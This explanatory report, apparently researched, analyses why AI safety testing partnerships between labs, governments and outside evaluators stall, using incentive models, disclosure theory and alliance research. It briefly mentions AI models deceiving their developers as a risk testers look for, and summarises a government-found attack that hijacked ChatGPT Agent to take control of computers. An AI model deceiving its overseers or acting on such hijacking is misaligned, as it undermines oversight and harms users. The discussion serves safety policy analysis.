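# Why formal safety partnerships between AI labs, governments and external evaluators stall

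## The parties, the agreements and what counts as a stall

A formal safety partnership in artificial intelligence (AI) is a written or publicly declared arrangement under which separate organizations test AI models, share safety information or review safety practices together. These partnerships cover the most capable models, often before their public release. Testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for signs that a model might work against its maker's intentions. The company that built the model owns nearly everything testers need, so outside testing starts with its consent. Companies, governments and independent testers have signed many such arrangements since 2023, mostly in the United States and Britain. Some have led to repaired security flaws, while for others little is public beyond the announcement.

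### Three parties and what they want

The first party is the developer, also called a lab, which is a company that builds the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Developers ask outsiders mainly for confirmation. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it uses outside testers to support its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build public trust in its own testing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to judge its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or has commercial value. Its solution is to let evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. Developers therefore want credible outside confirmation while keeping some information from the public, and these aims conflict when that information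 is also the evidence.

Government institutes are state bodies that test advanced models. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Biden administration set up its American counterpart in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its main role stayed more or less the same. By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story of that date carried by CNA. The likely reason is a late September executive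 order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they wrote "Artificial Intelligence", covered in Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

The institute's stated aims have changed along with its name. In August 2024 it wanted to advance the science of AI safety and give developers feedback on making their models safer, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By May 2026 the aims listed in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* were information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and the state of international competition, all of which an institute can achieve without publishing anything.

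The third party, the external evaluator, is separate from both the developer and the government. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, appears most often. Others include Apollo Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and commercial firms have begun to do this work too. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and be open about limits on access and about redactions (passages that an evaluator removes from a report at the developer's request). The Reuters report on this proposal, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, also describes the sticking point in the talks, which is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be exactly what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

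All three parties want the tests to happen. They differ over who should learn the results, and how much.

### What each instrument binds a party to do

A public pledge binds its maker only by reputation. If a signatory does nothing, critics can complain and journalists can write about it, but nobody can sue. In 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on security, information-sharing and transparency, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies promised internal controls and outside audits, is another such pledge. Indian Defense News reports that it is voluntary and "morally binding".

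A memorandum of understanding goes a step further by naming the parties and recording what they intend to do together, usually without giving either one a remedy in court. Under the memorandums of August 2024, the US institute was to receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their public release, and to research with each company how to evaluate and reduce risks. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* contrasts the memorandums, which provide for actual review of the models, with the earlier White House commitments. The memorandums are still voluntary, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) uses that word for the company's US and British agreements. They are also easy to rewrite after a change of government, without anyone breaking a promise. When NIST announced its new agreements in May 2026, it said the parties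 had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Private contracts are enforceable, so it matters whether they restrain the evaluator or the developer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. In return, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" variant, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A contract can also restrain the developer. Anthropic says that its terms with METR do not let it veto findings on risks, incidents and practices, and that METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

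A statute binds people who never agreed to it, and the state can punish a breach. But a law that founds or funds a testing institute does not oblige developers to hand over their models. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026, would write the US centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would protect the institute from abolition by decree, but would not give it a right to test models. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, does cover access for outside evaluators. It calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, does not specify what that means in practice, so the hardest part of the bargain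 remains unsettled even where a statute exists.

### Six steps, and how a partnership stalls

Getting from a promise to a safer model takes six steps. A partnership has stalled when it still formally exists but does not complete the next step.

| Step | Complete when | Stalled when |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A party publicly promises to test, to open its models or to share information | Nothing can stall yet, since no partnership exists before the pledge |
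| Agreed terms | The parties have put in writing what the evaluator may see, do and publish | The pledge stands, but no terms follow, or the terms omit part of what the pledge promised |
| Access | The evaluator can use the models, records and staff that the terms cover | The parties have signed, but the evaluator is still waiting, or gets less than the terms provide |
| Testing | The evaluator has run the agreed tests or reviewed the agreed material | The evaluator has access but lacks the people, time or tools to finish |
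| Reporting | The findings reach the readers for whom the terms intend them | Finished findings stay with the testers or the developer |
| Action | The developer or a government changes something, or gives its reason for changing nothing | The finding stands and nobody answers it |

A developer that renews its pledge every year but never opens talks has stalled at the stage of agreeing terms. Each later step is judged against the one before it, so the terms are judged against the pledge, and the access against the terms. Reporting needs particular care because some of the US centre's agreements support testing in classified settings. A report that reaches only officials is complete if the terms required no more. The public may deserve better, but that is an objection to the terms rather than evidence that reporting has stalled.

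By this measure, a narrowed agreement also counts as a partial stall. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company published its arrangements in November, and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that safety researchers said they fell well short of that promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Only the next set of terms can show whether the partnership has stalled at the terms, as the researchers describe, or is in a first phase, as the company describes.

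Three other situations can look like a stall from outside. One is open refusal, which closes the matter. For example, Anthropic told METR that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits. An evaluator may think the refusal is a mistake, but it is not waiting to receive the material.

In a planned pause, the parties have agreed in advance on a date or condition for resuming. According to the OpenAI terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI and Transluce, a group that studies how developers test their models, intend to hold a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The gap before that assessment is a planned pause. The status of a further METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems is less clear, because it has only preliminary agreement, "pending mutual agreement on the assessment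 scope", and no date in the quoted terms. In early December 2026 it is too soon to call that a stall, but it will have become one if the parties don't agree on a scope in 2027.

Slowness is the hardest to distinguish from a stall, because a slow partnership and a stalled one can look the same for months. A partnership is slow rather than stalled if someone can point to progress. One useful benchmark for pace is the US institute's first joint evaluation with its British counterpart, whose results it released less than three months after the agreements of August 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the tests, which covered an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on biology, cyber and software tasks and how well its safeguards held. That is probably close to the fastest a partnership can go, since Anthropic was a willing partner and had already let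 the British institute test an earlier version that summer. Even so, a partner that has had a model for a year and has no finding to report needs a better explanation than the difficulty of the work.

Sometimes the available evidence doesn't show whether a partnership has stalled. NIST launched a separate consortium on AI safety in 2024 with about 200 members, later growing to about 280. When the consortium re-emerged under a new name in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The members may have done a great deal in private, but outsiders cannot tell.

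### Timeline

- **November 2023.** At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments and leading developers back a role for governments in testing advanced models before release.
- **August 2024.** The US AI Safety Institute announces memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **June 2025.** The Commerce Department renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
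- **5 May 2026.** The centre announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **29 September 2026.** Leaders of six US technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **15 October 2026.** Anthropic announces that it has begun to give a team from METR employee-like access to its systems.
- **16 November 2026.** In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company.

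### The case that nothing has stalled

A sceptic could read that timeline as steady progress. Two developers had testing agreements with the US government in 2024. By the summer of 2026 the centre was working with five, which Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying models could do.

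At least one piece of work led to action, which counts against the claim that safety partnerships stall as a rule. In 2025 the centre's staff found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They combined these with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI describes this as one of several cases in which work with the two governments improved security.

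The objection is a good one, and it rules out any general verdict based on the number of disappointing announcements. But a signed agreement shows only that the parties reached the second step. The centre's own figure of 40 evaluations covers the fourth step, but not how many findings reached anyone outside the government and the company concerned, or how many led a developer to change a model. There is already reason to doubt that many findings reached outsiders, because the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The five agreements also concern only one government's testers. METR, Apollo Research and the other external evaluators are not part of them and negotiate their own terms with each company.

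## Why a partner signs but gives little: the incentives in a simple model

A developer can gain from signing a testing agreement and still lose by showing its testers much. Two simple models illustrate how. In the first, a single developer decides how much to show outside testers. In the second, two rival developers decide whether to spend time on joint safety work. Both models use invented numbers, so they show which quantities matter and the direction of their effects, but not how large those quantities are at OpenAI or Anthropic.

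### One developer and its testers

Suppose a developer can offer no access, shallow access or deep access. Shallow access might mean a few weeks of questioning the finished model, while deep access might add training records, internal documents and staff interviews. Being seen to take part is worth 10 to the developer, because customers and politicians think better of a company that lets outsiders in. A damaging finding would do it 40 in harm through delays, repairs and bad press. The probability of such a finding is 0.1 under shallow access and 0.3 under deep access, since testers who see more will find more.

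The developer's net benefit is 0 with no access, 10 − (0.1 × 40) = 6 with shallow access, and 10 − (0.3 × 40) = −2 with deep access. The developer therefore signs but grants only shallow access.

A party joins a partnership only if joining leaves it at least as well off as staying out, a condition economists call the "participation constraint". Shallow access meets that condition but deep access does not. With these numbers, the developer will accept at most a 0.25 probability of a damaging finding, which is the benefit of 10 divided by the loss of 40. An evaluator that insists on access that would raise the probability above 0.25 gets no agreement, so it has a reason to ask for less or to sign terms that leave the depth of access unspecified.

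In this model, penalising a developer for staying out does not lead it to give deeper access. Suppose public criticism, or a government that favours cooperative suppliers, lowers a developer's payoff by 5 if it refuses to take part. No access then has a payoff of −5, but shallow access still has a payoff of 6 and deep access −2, so the developer still picks shallow access. A penalty of 50 would not change its choice either, because the gap of 8 between shallow and deep access would stay the same. That gap is the extra 0.2 probability of a finding under deep access, multiplied by 40.

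The result changes if only deep access counts as taking part. A developer that offers shallow access then gets no credit for it, faces any penalty for staying out, and still risks a finding.

| Rule | No access | Shallow access | Deep access | Developer picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any access counts, no charge | 0 | 6 | −2 | Shallow |
| Any access counts, staying out costs 5 | −5 | 6 | −2 | Shallow |
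| Only deep access counts, no charge | 0 | −4 | −2 | None |
| Only deep access counts, staying out costs 5 | −5 | −9 | −2 | Deep |

In this model, the developer gives deep access when a charge for staying out is combined with a strict definition of taking part, because the charge of 5 is larger than the loss of 2 that deep access brings. Pressure to join doesn't set the depth of access by itself, and if there is a strict definition but no charge, the developer doesn't join.

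Confidentiality has only a limited effect on the developer's choice. Suppose testers agree to report to the developer first and allow time for repairs, which halves the developer's loss from a finding to 20. The developer's payoff is then 8 from shallow access and 4 from deep access. Deep access now meets the participation constraint, so the developer would accept it if it were the only option. But the developer still prefers shallow access, and will as long as findings cause it any loss and both kinds of access earn the same credit.

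### Why silence does not give a shallow partner away

A well-known result in economics implies that the public should not give the same credit of 10 for shallow access as for deep. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) takes the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so he states the true number.

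Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

By this argument, an AI developer with clean results from a deep examination would publish them, so readers should treat silence as bad news and shallow access as a sign that the developer expects trouble. If readers did this, shallow access would earn much less than 10. But the result depends on conditions that Grossman and Milgrom state, and several do not hold in AI testing.

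Grossman warns that his theorem holds only if disclosure is free, although *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a small cost is not enough to break it. The theorem fails only if the cost would leave some senders worse off than revealing the worst possible information for free. AI developers may well face costs that large, since the details of a test can help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. A developer with good results might then keep quiet too, and readers could not tell it apart from one with bad results. Such costs explain secrecy about test details better than secrecy about conclusions.

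A more serious problem is that readers don't know what evidence exists. Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common finding in later research is that full disclosure fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Developers are often in this position, and shallow access keeps them in it. If testers never saw the training records, they have no findings about those records for the developer to conceal, so it can honestly report none. Of all the failed conditions, this one probably matters most for partnerships, because the developer controls it through the depth of access it grants. The parties could partly fix the problem by publishing the list of agreed tests before anyone runs them. Readers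 would then know which results to expect and could draw conclusions if one were missing.

The theory also holds only if every sender wants to push beliefs in the same direction, as *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out. A finding that a model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems is bad news for a regulator but may be good news for an investor or a military customer. A developer might publish such a finding to impress one audience or hide it to calm another, so its silence can be read in more than one way.

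Readers also have limited attention. Grossman notes that buyers who know the few facts that matter can ask for them, but a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask about. In Milgrom's model, when a buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. A developer with 40 test results and readers who can absorb five would publish its best five. Sceptical readers would not be misled about the overall results, but they wouldn't learn which of the other 35 tests had gone badly.

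Finally, buyers in Grossman's model punish silence by paying less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that such market discipline is weak in AI, because customers struggle to judge how safe a complex system is and many of the people it might harm are not customers. Even readers who draw the right conclusion from a developer's silence may have no way to penalize the developer.

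### Two rivals with models to release

The single developer in the first model had no competitors. Now suppose two rival developers each have a new AI system almost ready. Each can hold its system back for a few weeks of joint safety work, or release it immediately. If both do the work, each gets 3, and if both release immediately, each gets 1. If one releases immediately while the other does the work, the one that releases gets 5 and the other gets 0.

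Game theorists label these payoffs R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), T for the temptation to defect (5) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Because T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gets more by releasing at once whether its rival does the work (5 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). Both developers therefore release and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had done the work.

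If the temptation falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because customers would rather wait for the tested model, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A developer that expects its rival to do the work now does best to join in, since 3 is more than 2, but one that expects its rival to release does best to release as well, since 1 is more than 0. Both developers may therefore keep doing the work, or both may keep releasing. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulated stag hunts between artificial players, and most pairings settled on the stag, but some settled on the hare.

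This difference affects what a partnership agreement can achieve. In the stag hunt, a developer that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability q expects a payoff of 3q from doing the work and 2q + (1 − q) from releasing early, so it should do the work if q is at least 0.5. A credible announcement or a visible first step can be enough to raise q to that level for both developers. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does nothing, because a developer that is certain its rival will cooperate gains even more by releasing early.

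*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Joint testing before a release has elements of both. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which game developers play depends on the danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping the most advanced capabilities in step with safety research.

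When the risk is low, all-out racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. The reverse is true when the risk is high, and at intermediate levels both are equilibria. Both firms can then prefer pacing and yet be stuck racing, much as in a stag hunt. In one worked example from this middle range, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. The leader gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow if it races immediately, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. Slowing down reduces its payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to make it race.

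Some developers may see no dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players each earn 2 per round and two safe players only 1, so within a single round both do better by being unsafe. The danger builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe can each expect 59 in total, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a collapse that wipes out their winnings. Joint safety therefore leaves them better off only if the chance of collapse is above about 13 per cent. Executives who privately put the risk lower would have no selfish reason to want the joint work, however well designed the agreement.

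### When the rivals meet again

Developers release models repeatedly, and repetition can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each does the joint work until the other releases early once, and never cooperates again after that. Whether cooperation lasts depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. For instance, the AI-race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ends with probability 0.2 after each round from the fifth onwards, so even a perfectly patient player should then value the next round at only 0.8.

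A developer that keeps cooperating gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If it breaks the agreement, it gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a developer will keep the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 2/4, or 0.5. If the temptation rises to T = 9, the minimum rises to 6/8, or 0.75. For a developer with a discount factor of 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 in both cases, while breaking it is worth 6.5 when T is 5 and 10.5 when T is 9. The higher temptation therefore leads the developer to break the agreement, even though it is as patient as before.

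A release race raises the temptation, T, if being first brings in customers who stay. It can also lower the discount factor, because a developer that expects one release to decide the contest has little reason to care about later rounds. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development becomes more like a game played once, and the incentive to cooperate weakens. They also acknowledge that being first may be worth less than people assume. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. If so, T is smaller and cooperation is easier to sustain, at least among developers who believe that being first is worth less.

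The formula assumes that a developer spots a rival's breach after one round. If detection takes two rounds, the rival collects T twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With the original numbers, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect when firms have internal models that rivals cannot yet see. If there is no such delay and the risk has an upper limit, grim trigger sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. With a delay, pacing survives in an intermediate range of risk only if the delay is short enough. Outside testers who can see internal models could therefore help rivals trust each other, even if they find no faults, provided they can tell the rival what they have seen.

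Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to release early, both will release early in every round, whatever their discount factor. Under grim trigger, one misunderstanding about whether a partner did its share would also end cooperation permanently.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, and most of them correspond to a quantity in this model. High trust means a high q. A large shared gain raises R, low exposure to an uncooperative rival raises S, a small advantage from cheating lowers T, and a large shared loss from mutual cheating lowers P. If P falls from 1 to 0, for example, the required discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.4. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a fear of antitrust scrutiny, which discourages cooperation by making joint work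 less rewarding. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) studied voluntary AI ethics guidelines with a model in which behaviour spreads through a population over time. They concluded that cooperation has the best chance in small groups where it requires little sacrifice and members think the risk of failure is high. The leading developers are a small group, but cooperation requires a larger sacrifice from them when it delays their releases.

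### What could make deep access worthwhile

So far the developers have cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption for most of their analysis, but they call it a "worst case scenario" and say they do not find it plausible. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. More realistic motives would change the outcome of the first model only if they were strong enough to overcome the gap of 8 between shallow and deep access.

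Reputation could motivate a partner to give deep access if the public rewarded it more than shallow access. The reputational benefit of deep access would have to be a little more than 18, compared with 10 for shallow access. Customers, journalists or officials would need to be able to tell the two apart, which is difficult when the terms are private.

Employees are better placed to notice, and Askell and colleagues point to evidence that technology workers care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. Suppose staff would resign or protest over superficial testing, and that avoiding this is worth 9 to the company. Deep access would then have a payoff of 7, compared with 6 for shallow access. Staff pressure could also change the game between rivals. If a developer that let down a cooperating partner lost more than 2 through resignations and reduced goodwill, its payoff from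 doing so would fall from 5 to below 3, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

The third motive is a real wish to find faults. A developer may want to find a flaw before release because it would do more damage afterwards. If this makes each finding worth 10 to the developer, the net loss from a finding falls from 40 to 30. Deep access then yields 1, which is acceptable, but shallow access yields 7. If each finding is worth 50, it brings a net gain of 10, and deep access yields 13 against 11 for shallow access. The preference switches at 40, where the value of a finding equals the loss it causes. A developer with a mild interest in finding faults will therefore accept deep access but still prefer shallow access.

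This suggests that developers will be most open about faults they can repair quickly. OpenAI had good reason to welcome the vulnerabilities that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent, because it could fix them quickly. Evidence that an AI model deceives its developers would be harder to welcome, since there may be no quick repair and the finding could delay a release. If the incentive model is roughly right, developers will probably give evaluators deeper access for security testing than for questions that might stop a launch.

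Anthropic's decision in October 2026 to give METR employee-like access is hard to reconcile with the payoffs of 6 and −2. Anthropic may have acted out of conviction, but the public may also have begun to reward deep access, or Anthropic may have expected findings to do less damage than before. We can't tell which from the announcement. Whether a developer keeps granting deep access after outsiders have lost interest would be better evidence of its motives, because most of the reputational reward will have gone by then.

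## What research on alliances and joint bodies says about slow cooperation

The incentive models explain shallow access by what each developer stands to gain and lose. Older research on military alliances, public partnerships and large organizations offers other reasons for slow cooperation, some of which apply even when every party wants the joint work to succeed. None of this research is about AI, so applying it to developers and their testers is an inference.

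### Why allies undersupply a shared good

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the smaller members of NATO spent a lower share of their income on defence than the United States did, although the European members were much nearer the front line. They treated defence as a collective good, meaning that nobody can stop a member from benefiting, or that one more member can benefit at little or no extra cost. Each ally pays the full cost of any forces it adds but gets only part of the benefit. It therefore stops adding forces once the next unit is worth less to it than it costs, even if the alliance as a whole would gain from more.

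An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in AI testing. Suppose two governments both benefit when a test leads a developer to repair a model, whoever ran it. Each test costs 5. Successive tests are worth 12, 9, 6 and 4 to the larger government and half as much to the smaller one (6, 4.5, 3 and 2). Alone, the larger government would run three tests and the smaller one would run one. Once they cooperate, the larger still runs three and the smaller runs none, because a fourth test would be worth only 2 to the smaller government. The larger government pays the whole cost and gets two thirds of the benefit. Neither runs a fourth test, although it would cost 5 and be worth 6 to the two together.

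If the larger government paid two-thirds of the cost of every test and the smaller paid one-third, the fourth test would cost the larger about 3.3 for a benefit of 4, and the smaller about 1.7 for a benefit of 2, so both would want it. Olson and Zeckhauser recommend this kind of cost-sharing. They think appeals to fairness are useless, because small allies that contribute little are acting in their own interest.

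Their evidence fits the theory fairly well. Across 14 NATO members in 1964, the rank correlation between national income and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. But for shared facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, where each ally paid an agreed percentage of every addition, smaller allies tended to pay more relative to their incomes (a correlation of −0.54). This comparison is imperfect because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

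Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser use its war against the independence movement in Angola to show how forces that a member raises for its own purposes can also strengthen an alliance. They conclude that some disagreement among allies can help, because it gives each ally its own reasons to contribute. Later economists developed this idea into the "joint product" model. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) surveys it alongside the original model.

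A government can keep an AI test report secret, but a fix to the model usually reaches everyone who uses it. The theory therefore predicts that when one large institute expands its testing, smaller ones will cut back on tests for the same risks but keep the work that benefits them privately, such as building expertise or gathering intelligence about foreign models. If smaller institutes kept expanding tests that duplicated a larger partner's, with no private gain to explain it, that would be evidence against the theory.

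### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies also have to balance two fears about their partners, which Snyder (1984) describes in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. One is abandonment, in which an ally withholds support when a state needs it. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags the state into a conflict it would rather avoid. A state can reduce the risk of abandonment by committing itself firmly, which gives the ally a reason to stay loyal. But an ally that is sure of support can take more risks, so entrapment becomes more likely. Keeping a distance has the opposite effects.

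In July 1914, at the end of the prewar decade that Snyder surveys, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary, its closest ally, against Serbia. The promise protected the alliance and helped pull Germany into a general war.

For an external evaluator, abandonment would mean losing access to a developer's models, and entrapment would mean lending its name to a release it has doubts about. An evaluator unsure of its access has a reason to soften its public criticism, and softer criticism makes it easier for the developer to present the evaluation as an endorsement. The theory predicts that evaluators will struggle to have both secure access and visible independence.

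Anthropic's terms with METR offer a way to test this, because they allow METR to dispute a redaction in public. If METR did so and Anthropic then renewed METR's access on equal or better terms, both fears would have eased together, and the dilemma would look weaker here than between states. It may well be weaker, because an evaluator and a developer have no common opponent and the evaluator's job is to find fault with its partner. In contrast, the 22 episodes of bargaining between allies that Snyder later drew on in *Alliance politics*, from 1879 to 1914, were all among European powers that faced rival states.

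### Collaborative inertia

Partners with good intentions can still get little done. In *Doing Things Collaboratively*, Huxham and Vangen (2004) draw on 15 years of work as facilitators, consultants and trainers for partnerships of companies, charities and public bodies. They call it "collaborative inertia" when a partnership achieves almost nothing, produces results extremely slowly, or succeeds only after a painful struggle.

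One cause of slow cooperation is confusion about aims. Each organization, and each person it sends, has aims beyond the declared purpose, and some of these stay hidden. One participant said their company wanted experience of doing business in China and cared little for the alliance's formal purpose. Discussing aims openly can reveal differences that nobody can reconcile, so partners often start work without full agreement or choose wording that no one could object to. This lets them begin, but they still disagree when they have to decide something specific, such as what an evaluator may publish.

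Unequal power causes trouble too. Huxham and Vangen found that power shifts from whoever drafts the contract to whoever administers the project, and that ordinary members may have influence only later. Power is therefore not always held by whoever controls the money, though many people assume it is. The ability to leave also gives a partner power. In one car-industry venture, a British company held most of the shares, but its American partner had more power because it could pull out and investment analysts were watching.

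The membership of a partnership changes as organizations merge or reorganize and the people who made it work move to other jobs. One group went through three versions in three years and ended up as a two-organization partnership with a different purpose.

Huxham and Vangen's remedy is a "trust-building loop". The partners form some expectation of each other, take a small risk, and aim for something modest that they will probably achieve. Success makes them more trusting, so they can try something more ambitious. Huxham and Vangen call the loop "inherently extremely fragile", since one reorganization or departure can undo it.

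For AI partnerships, this implies that a reorganization will slow the work even if the agreement survives. The US government's testing centre is an obvious case to check, because it has changed its name twice and renegotiated its agreements. We would need the dates of its evaluations, not just the published total, to see whether the pace dropped after each change. The theory would lose support if stable partnerships between two parties with clear aims stalled as often as large and changeable ones.

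There are two reasons for caution. Huxham and Vangen's evidence comes from partnerships they were helping, which may have had more trouble than most. Their definition also includes partnerships that succeed painfully, so very few would fall outside it. A stricter test is whether a partnership has completed its next step.

### Formal agreements and daily work

A partnership may also achieve little because its members got what they needed from it by signing. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to, and that these structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. For example, a company without a safety department looks negligent, and economic forecasts can reassure investors even if nobody in the company reads them.

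General rules often fit particular tasks badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organizations respond by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure while daily work goes on independently of it. They describe their goals as activities rather than results, so a hospital promises to treat patients, not to cure them. They also make inspection ceremonial. Accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies help sustain this because they often accept an organization's credentials at face value.

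Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. Staff who believe in the formal structure may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan also expect less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect each car a company makes, but they can't as easily show that a school failed to educate a graduate.

AI testing includes both kinds of product. Testers can check whether an attack on a model works, but nobody has an agreed way to show that a model is safe overall. We should therefore expect outside testing to lead to action on security flaws more often than on the broader question of whether a model is safe to release. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent fit this prediction, but the incentive model predicted the same thing for a different reason, so the case doesn't favour either explanation.

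A risk that is hard to measure, such as a model's tendency to deceive its developers, would be a better test. If developers repeatedly delayed releases or changed their training because outside reviewers had raised such a concern, decoupling would describe these partnerships poorly. Meyer and Rowan support their argument with illustrations and suggest studies that could test it, so their original article contains less direct evidence than Olson and Zeckhauser's.

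### What 137 cases found

*Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008) looks for conditions that help joint work across many fields. Ansell and Gash searched journals in several disciplines, ran keyword searches and followed citations to find 137 cases in which a public agency brought outsiders into formal decision-making. They dropped a planned statistical analysis because the studies used different terms and left out too much data. Instead, they built a model from a first group of studies, including the best-known theoretical ones, and revised it against further groups chosen at random.

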